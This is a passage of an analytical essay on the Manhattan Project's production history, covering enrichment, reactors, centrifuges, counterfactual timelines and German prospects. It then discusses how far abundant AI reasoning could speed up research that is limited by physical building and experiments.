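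The reactor was therefore only partly the same. Its graphite and 2,004 tube positions dated from 1944, but the pumps, the slugs and many of the tubes were new. The enriched slugs also used up some of the diffusion plants' work, so a little of the extra plutonium came at the expense of enriched uranium. General Electric estimated that, without its improvements, it would have needed another $225 million of plant to make the plutonium it produced through 1950. The company was describing its own performance, but the size of the later increases makes the estimate plausible.

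Running hotter also caused damage. The first slug ruptured in May 1948, and Hanford had 115 ruptures in 1951. By 1953 each reactor needed about 200 new tubes a year. Ruptures still reduced operating time in 1958, when the share of operating time lost at Hanford rose from 3.1% in the first quarter to 6.5% in the second, according to *Special Nuclear Materials*, a progress report from that year. The reactors also released more radioactivity into the Columbia, about 14,500 curies a day by 1960, and fish concentrated some of it in their tissues. Wartime managers would have had to accept similar risks to run the B reactor much above its design power.

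### A learning rate for enrichment

Economists often measure experience by a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. The uranium accounts record kilograms but not costs or electricity use, so a learning rate cannot be calculated from them directly. The separative-work formula allows two rough substitutes.

If the waste contained 0.3% uranium-235, the highly enriched uranium produced in 1949 took about 330,000 units of separative work. That produced in 1961 took about 16.5 million, 50 times as much and enough for about 1,500 Hiroshima bombs. Over the same period the number of diffusion stages rose from about 2,900, not counting K-27, to about 10,800. Separative work per stage therefore rose about 13-fold while cumulative output doubled about six times, so each doubling reduced the number of stages needed per unit of work by about a third.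 The newer stages were larger, so some of that reduction reflects their size rather than better technology.

An estimate based on spending gives a similar but less reliable result. The last expansion, which began in the autumn of 1952, raised the Commission's total plant investment to $7.5 billion, five times the 1947 level. If spending on enrichment grew in the same proportion, capital per unit of separative work fell to about a tenth, or by about 30% for each doubling. That assumption is doubtful, because enrichment may have received more than a proportional share of the new money. The estimate also ignores inflation, which would make the real fall larger, and the cost of electricity, which diffusion plants used in enormous quantities.

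Finished plants provide better evidence of improvement. All three Portsmouth buildings were in full operation by February 1956. The plant made 25.4 tonnes of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium in 1957 and 39.8 tonnes in 1961, an increase of 57% with no new process building. Some of the increase could have come from richer feed or a decision to make less low-enriched uranium, but several years of experience probably helped.

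### Budgets and demand

These increases don't show how fast production could have grown. Output of highly enriched uranium fell by almost half in 1951, to 1.1 tonnes, in the middle of the Korean War, even though operators still knew how to run K-25. The rise after 1952 followed decisions the government made in 1949 and 1950 for political reasons, and with more money the government could have started the same plants several years earlier. The learning rates have the same weakness, because an idle or underused plant looks like an inefficient one.

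Demand even more clearly explains the fall in production. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the country needed less fissile material, and in 1965 output of highly enriched uranium dropped by two-thirds. Operators closed the eight oldest Hanford reactors between December 1964 and January 1971. Two of these, the K reactors, were still running at about 4,100 megawatts in their final years, more than twice their design power.

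## How much perfect foresight could have saved, and the case of the centrifuge

American output after 1945 depended too heavily on budgets to show how useful better knowledge would have been during the war. A more direct approach is to estimate when the first bomb would have been ready if the project had known in September 1942 what it knew in August 1945, with the same workers, factories and raw materials.

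Adding up the delays from every mistake in the plant histories would greatly overstate the time that perfect foresight could have saved, because many of the delays overlapped. DuPont and its contractors spent fifteen months on the bonded slug, for example, but the slugs were ready within about two weeks of the first Hanford pile. The total should include only delays on the critical path, the chain of steps in which any delay makes the bomb late.

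The answer also depends on what kind of knowledge the project receives. A president who knows only that a bomb is possible can decide to pay for one. Managers who know which methods work can start the useful plants sooner, and engineers who know how to run those plants can avoid the shorted coils and broken insulators.

### The answers of 1945 in the hands of 1942

The gun-type bomb could not be completed until Y-12's calutrons had produced enough uranium. The next table starts from the earlier estimate of Y-12's output without its operating troubles and adds one kind of knowledge at a time. Each row includes the gains from the rows above it.

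| Knowledge added | Main assumption | Uranium for the first bomb complete | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Mid-July 1945 | – |
| How to run the calutrons | Same buildings, finished on the same dates | Mid-April 1945 | 3 months |
| How to link the plants | S-50 feeds Y-12 from the start, and K-25 from September 1944 | Late January to mid-February 1945 | 5 to 6 months |
| Finished drawings in autumn 1942 | Work on the plants starts three months sooner | Late October to mid-November 1944 | 8 to 9 months |
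| A working implosion design | The bomb needs half as much uranium | Early July 1944 | 12 months |

The first gain is the best supported, because it assumes only that the calutrons ran from the beginning as well as they did in the winter of 1944–45. The gain in the next row requires a separate steam supply for S-50. The search for a barrier and the hunt for leaks delayed K-25 by about seven months. This delay is one of the project's best-known troubles, but it may have mattered little, because slightly enriched feed from an earlier K-25 would have brought the uranium forward by only about a month beyond what S-50 could do.

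The three-month head start in the fourth row is the gap between Groves's authorisation of Y-12 and the ground-breaking. It is doubtful because skilled workers and generators were scarce. The last row depends on Los Alamos having an implosion bomb ready by the summer of 1944. The laboratory took twelve months to develop one after July 1944 and spent much of that time finding out what worked, so if it had known the answers when it opened in April 1943, it could probably have met the earlier date. The amount of uranium such a bomb would have saved is a guess.

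The plutonium route leads to a similar date if the Hanford buildings are also completed on their real dates. Operators who understood xenon could have had the B pile at full power by about 8 October 1944, eleven days after start-up, which is how long the F pile took. After 80 days the pile would have held about 18 kg of plutonium. If the operators had then discharged the richest 70 tons, at roughly 100 grams a ton, cooled them for 35 days and processed a ton a day, they would have separated enough for one core by about 10 April 1945, six weeks sooner than they did. If shipping the plutonium and making the metal parts had taken as long as they really did, the core would have been ready in early May. With a design already known to work, Los Alamos could have put the core straight into a bomb instead of using it at Trinity.

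If the project had known how to run the plants, it would therefore have had a first bomb of either kind at about the time Germany surrendered, on 8 May 1945. Perfect foresight from September 1942 would probably have saved three to nine months, and at most a year.

Partial foresight might have done harm. Ord suggests that if the Americans had foreseen the plutonium-240 problem earlier, they might have abandoned plutonium altogether, because implosion looked so difficult.

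### Knowing that a bomb is possible

The estimates so far begin in September 1942, nearly four years after the discovery of fission. The American programme was small for about three of those years. By Ord's count, it spent $15 million before Groves's appointment and about $1.8 billion in the three years after.

The government's Uranium Committee, led by the physicist Lyman Briggs, first met on 21 October 1939. According to Smyth, its report mentioned both atomic power and a bomb, and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements. According to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*, Adamson, an army representative at the meeting, suspected that some émigrés wanted public money for their private research. He told them that morale, not weapons, won wars, and then offered $6,000 for graphite.

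Scientists also thought in small sums. Karl Cohen, a chemist who worked with Harold Urey at Columbia, later told the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that he and Urey had estimated in 1939 that developing fast centrifuges would cost up to $100,000. "So then we knew it was impossible!" he said. Cohen was earning less than $2,000 a year in 1939. Benford repeats the remark in Boing Boing's *Making a better World War II* (2017).

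Ord blames much of the delay on individuals. Britain's MAUD committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Briggs filed its report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told Ernest Lawrence about the results, and Lawrence pressed for action in Washington. Ord also lists Vannevar Bush among those who held the work back, and thinks several individuals may each have shifted the date of the bomb by up to a year or more.

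Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, puts more weight on the committee's conclusions. By early 1941 its members thought a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon, and he doubts that the United States would have had one by the summer of 1945 if they had kept that view. He is sceptical that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt made much difference, since a similar committee might have formed without it. In his account, the British report mattered because it changed the Americans' estimate of how hard a bomb would be to build. That fits the Nuclear Museum's description of the report as the proof that Bush and Conant had been waiting for.

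The two explanations imply different amounts of lost time. If the trouble was a report left in a filing cabinet, prompt circulation would have saved at most the five months that, by Ord's account, Briggs kept it from his colleagues. If the trouble was a wrong estimate, the delay began earlier. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in Britain that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 could run on fast neutrons and need not be enormous. This apparently took them only a few days, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). As late as May 1941, an American review still described slow-neutron bombs, which would have fizzled.

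With the British calculation and a willing president, the American effort might have started in earnest in 1940 or early 1941, a year or two sooner than it did. Popp and colleagues think that a well-funded programme could have done the basic research of 1939–42 in much less time. But scientists who knew that a bomb was possible would still have had to work out how to make its material. Glenn Seaborg's group confirmed only in May 1941 that plutonium-239 fissions readily, and Lawrence did not have a convincing uranium beam until that December. More money would have produced these results sooner, but how much sooner is unknown. The Soviet Union knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work and had stolen designs, and it still needed four years to build its own.

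The project therefore probably lost more by starting late than through any problem inside its plants, though this estimate is much rougher. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, an essay on Richard Rhodes's history, agrees that the project could have started much earlier and argues that the compressed schedule was the main reason for its enormous cost. With an earlier start, Groves would have had time to drop some of the methods he had to pursue in parallel.

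### The centrifuge during the war

The gas centrifuge, which nearly every modern enrichment plant uses, was one of the methods the project dropped. It spins uranium hexafluoride in a cylinder so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones collect nearer the middle. The separation depends on the difference between the two masses, not on their ratio as in gaseous diffusion, so the method works as well for a heavy element as for a light one.

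Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, had used a fast centrifuge to separate the isotopes of chlorine in the late 1930s. The navy began funding his uranium work in 1940 with a grant of $6,353.57, according to Virginia Magazine's *One professor put UVA in the race for the A-bomb* (2020). He had trouble getting uranium hexafluoride, and by September 1941, after more than a year, he could send Briggs only a one-gram sample. His funding had risen to $95,000 that August, nearly four times what the other methods received.

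American advisers still preferred the centrifuge. The British doubted that industry could reproduce the precision of a laboratory instrument, but a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported in November 1941 that the method was practical and further advanced than gaseous diffusion. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* gives Urey's estimate that producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would take 40,000 to 50,000 machines, and 100 grams a day would take 6,000. The electrical manufacturer Westinghouse offered to make 1,000 a month, beginning six months after an order.

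In May 1942 the project's leaders set aside $38 million of an $80 million programme for a 100-gram centrifuge plant that was to start in January 1944, according to army records cited in Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*. By that autumn Beams's machine was achieving only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, so the plant might need as many as 25,000 machines. Westinghouse's full-scale model vibrated dangerously at certain speeds, and its motors and bearings kept failing. In November the committee that oversaw the project left the centrifuge out of its full-scale plans and gave it only a small research budget.

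The centrifuge came back briefly as a finishing stage. In February 1943, when K-25 was expected to stop at about 36% enrichment, engineers sketched a plant of 624 large centrifuges to take its product to 90%. So few machines would have been enough because K-25 would already have done most of the separative work. Nobody built that plant either, though two machines did run at a pilot plant in New Jersey later that year.

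The project ended its centrifuge work in the middle of the barrier crisis at K-25. In December 1943 the planners estimated that 30,000 centrifuges could make 0.4 kg a day by December 1945 and 1 kg a day by September 1946. Urey thought the centrifuge was ahead of gaseous diffusion. A letter of 1 January 1944 in Reed's slides accepts that the centrifuge programme should end, but cites Urey in urging that K-25 be cut back too, "if not terminated altogether". On 19 January, three days after choosing K-25's new barrier, Groves told Conant that he could not justify extending the centrifuge work.

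Accounts differ on how close the centrifuge was to being ready for industrial use. Reed writes that by early 1944 a full-scale prototype had run at nearly production speed and that the pilot units had achieved close to the separation that theory predicted. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear scientist who studied Beams's papers, told Virginia Magazine that the machine could run for short periods in the laboratory but not continuously in industrial use. Both accounts can be right, because a plant would have needed thousands of machines running day and night for a year or more, and two units in New Jersey could not show that this would work.

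### What the later inventors had that Beams lacked

After the war the United States lost interest in the centrifuge because gaseous diffusion worked. The Soviet Union put about 60 experts, including captured Austrians and Germans, to work on it under the physicist Max Steenbeck, with the Austrian Gernot Zippe as lead experimenter. In History News Network's *Who Invented the Centrifuge?*, Zippe recalled, "Everybody was laughing and said, 'This will never work.'" By the early 1950s the group had a machine that ran reliably. After his release in 1956 Zippe moved west, and in 1958 and 1959 he reproduced the work at Beams's university.

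Kemp's *The End of Manhattan* tells this history, and Wellerstein (2012) summarises its argument in *Zippe's Centrifuges*. The solution needed no new physics or special material. It combined a few engineering ideas, most of them dating from around 1900, that made the machine stable and nearly free of friction. Kemp therefore attributes the wartime failure to an underdeveloped preliminary design rather than to the limits of 1940s industry. Ord draws a similar lesson, that the American and Soviet teams of the war years committed too early to one basic design and then only adjusted it. The Americans lacked the willingness, or the time, to reconsider the layout of the whole machine.

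Wellerstein suggests an organisational cause. The project is famous for trying every method at once, but it usually gave each method to one laboratory under one leading scientist, and if that person went in the wrong direction, nobody else was exploring another. This is a good point about the choice of design, but it somewhat overstates how concentrated the work was, since Urey's group at Columbia and the Westinghouse engineers also worked on the centrifuge. They seem to have only improved the same kind of machine. In Germany, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth also copied Beams's type, so three groups in two countries started from the same layout.

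Popp and colleagues disagree with Kemp about materials. They write that modern centrifuges succeeded because of a materials programme that took many years. But Kemp's argument requires only that Zippe's machine, not a modern commercial centrifuge, was possible in the 1940s.

The centrifuge turned out to use far less energy than other methods, and Ord puts it at about 50 times their efficiency. In a 1960 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, described by Burr (2015), Union Carbide estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for gaseous diffusion. Wellerstein, following Kemp, reports that at least twenty countries have since built or acquired centrifuge technology.

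### Would centrifuges have saved a year?

In his novel *The Berlin Project*, Benford imagines that centrifuges would have produced the bomb sooner. In Uchronia's outline of the plot, centrifuge work is further along when the United States enters the war, the Manhattan Project adopts centrifuges in place of gaseous diffusion, and a single uranium bomb is ready by 6 June 1944, fourteen months before Hiroshima. According to Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, Benford has also argued outside the novel that one decision could have brought the bomb a year earlier, and people have repeated that figure in online discussions.

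Westinghouse's offer makes it possible to check the claim. Suppose the factory adds 1,000 machines every month and each one starts work at once. Daily output then rises steadily, and the total rises with the square of the time:

*grams of uranium-235 = ½ × (grams a day added each month) × 30.4 × (months)²*

With Urey's figure of 6,000 machines for 100 grams a day, each month's machines add 16.7 grams to daily output, and making the 51 kg in the Hiroshima bomb takes 14 months. With the pessimistic figure of 25,000 machines, they add 4 grams, and the 51 kg takes 29 months. In both cases, the six months between the order and the first delivery are extra.

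| Order placed | 6,000 machines for 100 g a day | 25,000 machines for 100 g a day |
|---|---|---|
| January 1942 | September 1943 | December 1944 |
| November 1942 | July 1944 | October 1945 |

Ordering centrifuges in November 1942, when the committee made its choice, would have saved a year against the actual date of mid-July 1945 if the machines had worked as Urey hoped, but lost three months if they had been as poor as Beams's. Benford's date of June 1944 is not absurd, because it falls within the range for an order placed just after Pearl Harbor.

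This calculation is optimistic, though. It leaves out the time needed to put up the buildings, connect thousands of machines and fill them with gas, and it assumes that no machine breaks down. The planners of December 1943 expected to need two years to reach 0.4 kg a day. If they had begun in November 1942 on the same timetable, and we ignore any uranium produced before the plant reached that rate, the uranium would have been complete around March 1945, four months earlier than it was.

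It also assumes that a finished design existed when Westinghouse took the order. If the planners had known only that centrifuges could be made to work, Beams or someone else would still have had to find the design, which took Steenbeck's group several years in peacetime. Much work remained even after the design was found. The 1960 study estimated that highly industrialised countries such as Germany or Sweden would need about five years to reach bomb-grade uranium with centrifuges, and it reported no known case of anyone successfully running even two of them linked together. An emergency programme would have been faster, but five years from January 1942 would have ended in January 1947.

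The centrifuge's fiftyfold gain in energy efficiency does not show that it would have produced uranium much sooner, because a lack of electricity did not delay the uranium. A centrifuge plant would still have needed thousands of precisely made machines.

A saving of about a year is thus possible, but it is at the favourable end of the range and requires the project to have had Zippe's centrifuge design on paper by the end of 1942.

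### Germany, with a limit of four years

Popp, de Klerk and Reed consider a different counterfactual, whether Germany could have afforded a project like the American one and finished it in time, judging by the Manhattan Project's recorded costs, labour and durations. They take the V-2 rocket as an upper limit. It cost about 2 billion marks and used some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced labourers, a third of whom died.

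By this standard a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. They attribute two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labour to it, and Oak Ridge alone cost about $1.2 billion. They put that at three times the cost of the V-2, but at their exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, it is one and a half times. Electricity would not have ruled out a plant like Y-12, which used about 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours in 23 months, or roughly 1% of German output. The stronger objections are the money, the workforce and how large a target the plant would have been for Allied bombers.

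Germany would have had a better chance with plutonium. Hanford cost about half as much as the V-2 programme, and German scientists could infer from an American paper of June 1940 that a reactor would make a new element suitable for a bomb. To affect the war, the bombs would have had to be ready by about the time of the Normandy landings in June 1944, four years later. The Allies took more than five years from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to Trinity. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive, well-coordinated project by about mid-1940 and met no major delay, but that even then success was very unlikely.

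Germany's supplies of materials suggest how unlikely it was to produce a plutonium bomb. It had chosen heavy water for its reactors, and the plant it controlled in Norway eventually made 180 kg a month. An American heavy water reactor that ran at only 300 kilowatts, far too little to make plutonium for a bomb, held about 6,300 kg, or 35 months of that output. Germany produced about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal in the whole war, less than one load for the small X-10 pile. To make a bomb, it would have had to expand both supplies enormously and put the reactors and chemical plants underground.

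Popp and colleagues also revise the usual story about Walther Bothe's graphite measurement. Reed had earlier called the measurement an error, but it now appears to have been correct for the impure graphite Bothe had, so knowing about boron would still have helped.

The German programme never got far enough for any of these shortages to decide its outcome. Nobody in it produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no basis for committing large sums, and Popp and colleagues say that Germany never tried to build a bomb. The delay was learning time of the most basic kind. If someone had done the same calculation in 1940, the project would then have run into build time, which Germany probably could not have spared.

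Neither counterfactual can be checked against an outcome. Events could prove Groves's forecasts for the summer of 1945 right or wrong, but nothing can now confirm that better-run calutrons would have delivered a bomb's worth of uranium in April. Wellerstein warns that history is "a chaotic system" in which nobody can change one variable and know the result. The resource-based estimate for Germany is more reliable about what was impossible than about what was possible, because a reactor needed enough heavy water but could still fail with it.

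Removing only the known faults also biases estimates of the time saved towards optimism. The engineers discovered xenon poisoning only when a pile ran at high power, and a project that avoided the recorded faults would have reached later stages sooner and run into any unknown problems there. A wartime centrifuge plant would have had unexpected problems of its own, and nobody knows what they would have been.

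## What the case implies for AI that is rich in thought and short of materials

AI might make research effort abundant while factories, materials and waiting times stay as they are. The estimate that perfect foresight would have saved the Manhattan Project three to nine months, and at most a year, bears on how much faster such a world could build something new. Ord wrote his study of the bomb partly for people planning technologies such as AI, though he offers it only as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land".

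Perfect foresight includes facts that no amount of thinking could provide. Engineers with foresight would have known how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons. The best theorists of 1942 could only have listed fission products that might absorb strongly, then waited for somebody to measure them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos, makes the same point: "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." The foresight estimates therefore overstate what thought alone could have achieved.

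### Insight, grind and the price of speed

Ord places the steps towards a bomb on a scale from insight to grind. Insight is the ability of very talented people to make sudden progress, and grind is steady progress that a government can buy with money and lower-skilled labour. Most steps lie in between. Implosion was close to pure insight, and Ord doubts that it would have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Enrichment was mostly grind. Ord quotes an estimate that only 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part in the project, which employed about half a million people in all.

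Abundant AI would end the shortage of insight, but it would not eliminate learning time, because much of the learning, like the building, was laborious physical work. Kistiakowsky's division used more than 20,000 test lenses because nobody had an adequate theory of them. The makers of K-25's barrier raised the share of acceptable samples from 5% to 45% over several months of trials. More thinkers might have chosen better trials, but somebody would still have had to cast the explosives and make the samples.

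In a Windows on Theory essay on Richard Rhodes's history, the computer scientist Boaz Barak focuses on money. Whenever the project had three possible approaches, it tried all three, and whenever it had to choose between money and time, it spent the money. As evidence that the spending bought speed, he notes that many countries later built bombs, or came close, far more cheaply. He expects AI to follow the same path from impossible to inevitable as its costs fall, and he infers that pausing its development would probably make little difference in the long run.

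But later countries also knew that a bomb would work, and many had the centrifuge, so part of the fall in cost came from knowledge. If much of Groves's spending was insurance against what he did not know, abundant thought would have made the bomb cheaper but not necessarily earlier. To finish sooner as well, he would have had to move the people and equipment he saved to the plants that mattered most. K-25 and S-50 together brought the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb forward by two months at most. Some of the thousands of workers who built K-25 might have finished Y-12's second group of racetracks sooner.

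### The arithmetic of faster thought

The simplest model of an AI that can think but not build leaves build time alone and divides learning time by a speed-up factor:

*total time = build time + learning time / speed-up*

Groves took charge 34 months before mid-July 1945, when Los Alamos tested the plutonium bomb and Oak Ridge shipped the last uranium for the uranium bomb. If foresight would have saved nine of those months, learning time was nine months and build time was 25. The next table also uses learning times of three and twelve months. The last column counts from the discovery of fission, so it adds all 45 months before Groves's appointment to the nine months of learning time.

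| Speed-up of learning | 3 months of learning | 9 months of learning | 12 months of learning | From December 1938, 54 months of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 months | 34 months | 34 months | 79 months |
| 2 times | 32.5 | 29.5 | 28 | 52 |
| 5 times | 31.6 | 26.8 | 24.4 | 35.8 |
| 10 times | 31.3 | 25.9 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| 100 times | 31.0 | 25.1 | 22.1 | 25.5 |
| Unlimited | 31 | 25 | 22 | 25 |

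Doubling the speed of learning halves the learning time, and a tenfold speed-up removes nine-tenths of it. With nine months of learning, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up saves less than a month. The project could never take less than the 25 months of building, so even unlimited thought would have made it only 34/25, or about 1.4, times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

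Physical production looks like the limit on the Manhattan Project's pace, because engineers with every answer in September 1942 would still have needed about two years to build the plants, wind the magnets and accumulate the fissile material.

Thought makes much more difference in the last column, where the whole effort becomes about three times as fast. But that column counts as learning time many months that better thinking would not have shortened. An AI that had done Frisch and Peierls's calculation in a second would still have had to persuade the committee whose chairman filed the British report away.

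DeBardeleben lists four things that would stay scarce if reasoning became abundant: the selection of good questions, access to the physical world, the validation of results, and accountable authority. He argues that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something inference cannot supply, such as a measurement or public legitimacy. This is his reply to the objection that capable AI would also make selection and validation easier, since both involve reasoning.

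### Thought that changes what has to be built

The 25 months of build time apply to the plants that Groves actually ordered, and better thinking might have led him to order different ones. A planner who saw how thermal diffusion could feed the calutrons might have ordered S-50 more than a year earlier. An implosion bomb would have needed less uranium, and a working centrifuge might have replaced much of Oak Ridge. On this argument, a cleverer planner would have found a plan that took less time to build.

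The argument is sound, but its effect on this project was probably limited. Favourable estimates for an early implosion design and for centrifuges ordered in November 1942 both put the first bomb's uranium at about July 1944. That is a year earlier than the real date, but still 22 months after Groves's appointment, and someone would still have had to build thousands of machines.

Current research offers better examples of thought saving experimental time. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his group spent nearly ten years finding out how certain superbugs pass on antibiotic resistance. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), he described the problem to the company's AI system, Co-Scientist, in 2024, before his group had published its answer. Within two days the system returned five explanations and ranked the correct one first. The company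 says that starting with this idea would have saved the group years. The group would still have had to do the experiments that proved it.

In another case the company describes, Gary Peltz at Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are a small sample, and the company selected both stories. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can improve the choice of the next experiment even where experiments are the slowest step, and both stories fit that argument. At Hanford, such help might have spared DuPont some of the failed slug designs, but irradiated slugs would still have had to cool for as many weeks.

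### If AI also speeds up building

A third view is that build time need not stay fixed. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, an institute that studies the impact of AI, discuss an "industrial explosion" in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that build more machines, and finally controls atomic-scale manufacturing. They think the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in physical industry than in software.

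Forethought's researchers estimate that the first phase alone could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling as office workers move to manual jobs. Y-12 provides some support, though the plant had started very badly. Each calutron beam there yielded about 20 times as much uranium-235 in the winter of 1944–45 as a year earlier, partly through steadier operation and better maintenance.

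In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated that an economy that needed no human workers could double in size about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. He based this on US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He argues that a few tasks only people could do would not stop this growth. If one task in 20 still needed people, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

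The start would be much slower, because few robots exist and the machine tools to build them are scarce. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation to take about four. The Manhattan Project took less than three years after Groves's appointment, so an urgent project that began when such AI first arrived would rely mostly on existing industry. Binder's estimate also assumes known production methods, whereas K-25 and Hanford were the first plants of their kind.

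Urgency has sped up production without AI in the past. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that, in the most comparable cases, shocks such as mobilisation in the Second World War made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. The Manhattan Project already had wartime priority, so AI would have had to provide a similar gain on top of that.

To see what that would do, the model can divide build time too. About four months of it should stay fixed, because the earlier estimate for Hanford allowed 80 days for uranium to sit in the pile and 35 for it to cool. With nine months of learning sped up tenfold, the formula becomes:

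*total months = 4 + 21 / (speed-up of building) + 9/10*

| Speed-up of building | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 25.9 months |
| 1.4 times | 19.9 months |
| 2.2 times | 14.4 months |
| 10 times | 7.0 months |

Building 2.2 times as fast saves 11.5 months, which is more than unlimited thought could save, because building took longer than the nine months of learning. If building were ten times as fast, the wait for the reactor would make up more than half of the total time. Discharging the slugs early would shorten that wait but require a larger chemical plant.

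The result depends almost entirely on the building factor, which nobody has measured for AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also treats the technology explosion and the industrial explosion separately. The distinction matters here because designing a better factory does not by itself let an AI build it faster.

### Where research stalls now

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The survey recruited through online panels,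 which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and it relied on scientists' impressions without measuring their discoveries.

Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Robots might relieve the laboratory bottleneck, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, said that automation so far mostly covers some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. Google DeepMind says that automated laboratories cannot speed up cell growth or chemical reactions.

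The speed-up formula gives a rough ceiling for research as a whole. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), the AI company Anthropic estimates that researchers spend 28.6% of their time gathering data, which often involves physical work. If AI did everything else instantly and left data gathering unchanged, research would go 3.5 times as fast. The true ceiling is probably higher, because AI can gather some data using only a computer.

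The limit that physical work places on gains from AI varies a great deal between fields. In the scenarios of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step multiplies it by up to 16. If the maximum gain is one divided by the physical share of the work, a 16-fold gain would mean that physical steps make up only about 6% of the work, though Anthropic's model may combine the steps differently.

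In *Science at the Frontier*, a study from OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents used an OpenAI plan for academic researchers, so they were likely to think well of AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji also warn that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain slow. The two views are compatible, since a field can speed up by half and still be limited by its laboratory work.

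### Software, a fixed goal and critical mass

Some research requires almost no time to build things. DeBardeleben describes a public table that lists the largest known networks of 126 kinds. A computer can check each new record exactly. Between January and 7 October 2026, mathematicians and their AI systems replaced 192 records across 80 of the 126 entries. That October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI estimated that the average result took about as much work as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its public chatbot. Formalising, reviewing and absorbing the results then became the slow part.

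Some AI research can progress without new materials, because software needs no enrichment plant. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* discusses whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles their quality. If it does, better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, and those researchers improve the algorithms further. The available estimates don't settle the question. If the loop works, AI could improve a long way before its developers need new factories. But AI experiments use chips and electricity, and adding more of either takes time.

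The Manhattan Project also had one fixed goal, so Groves could not choose to make something easier than fissile material. Scientists with abundant AI can move to problems where thinking is most of the work, so science as a whole might speed up more than any single project within it. A company that needs one particular drug has less choice. The fixed goal did have one advantage: an explosion in the desert settled whether the design worked, while a biologist may need years of trials to learn as much about a treatment.

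Peacetime projects may also have more slack for AI to remove. Hanford's postwar H reactor took longer to build than the wartime B reactor, even though its builders had a working model to copy.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles. In a pile below critical size, a disturbance dies away, but in a larger one it grows. Turing asked whether a machine could respond to an idea with an ever-growing series of further ideas. The software loop is a modern version of his question about whether growth can sustain itself, whereas the argument from fissile material is about how long the physical steps take. Fermi's first pile sustained a chain reaction in December 1942, but the first pile that could make plutonium in bulk started up almost 22 months later.
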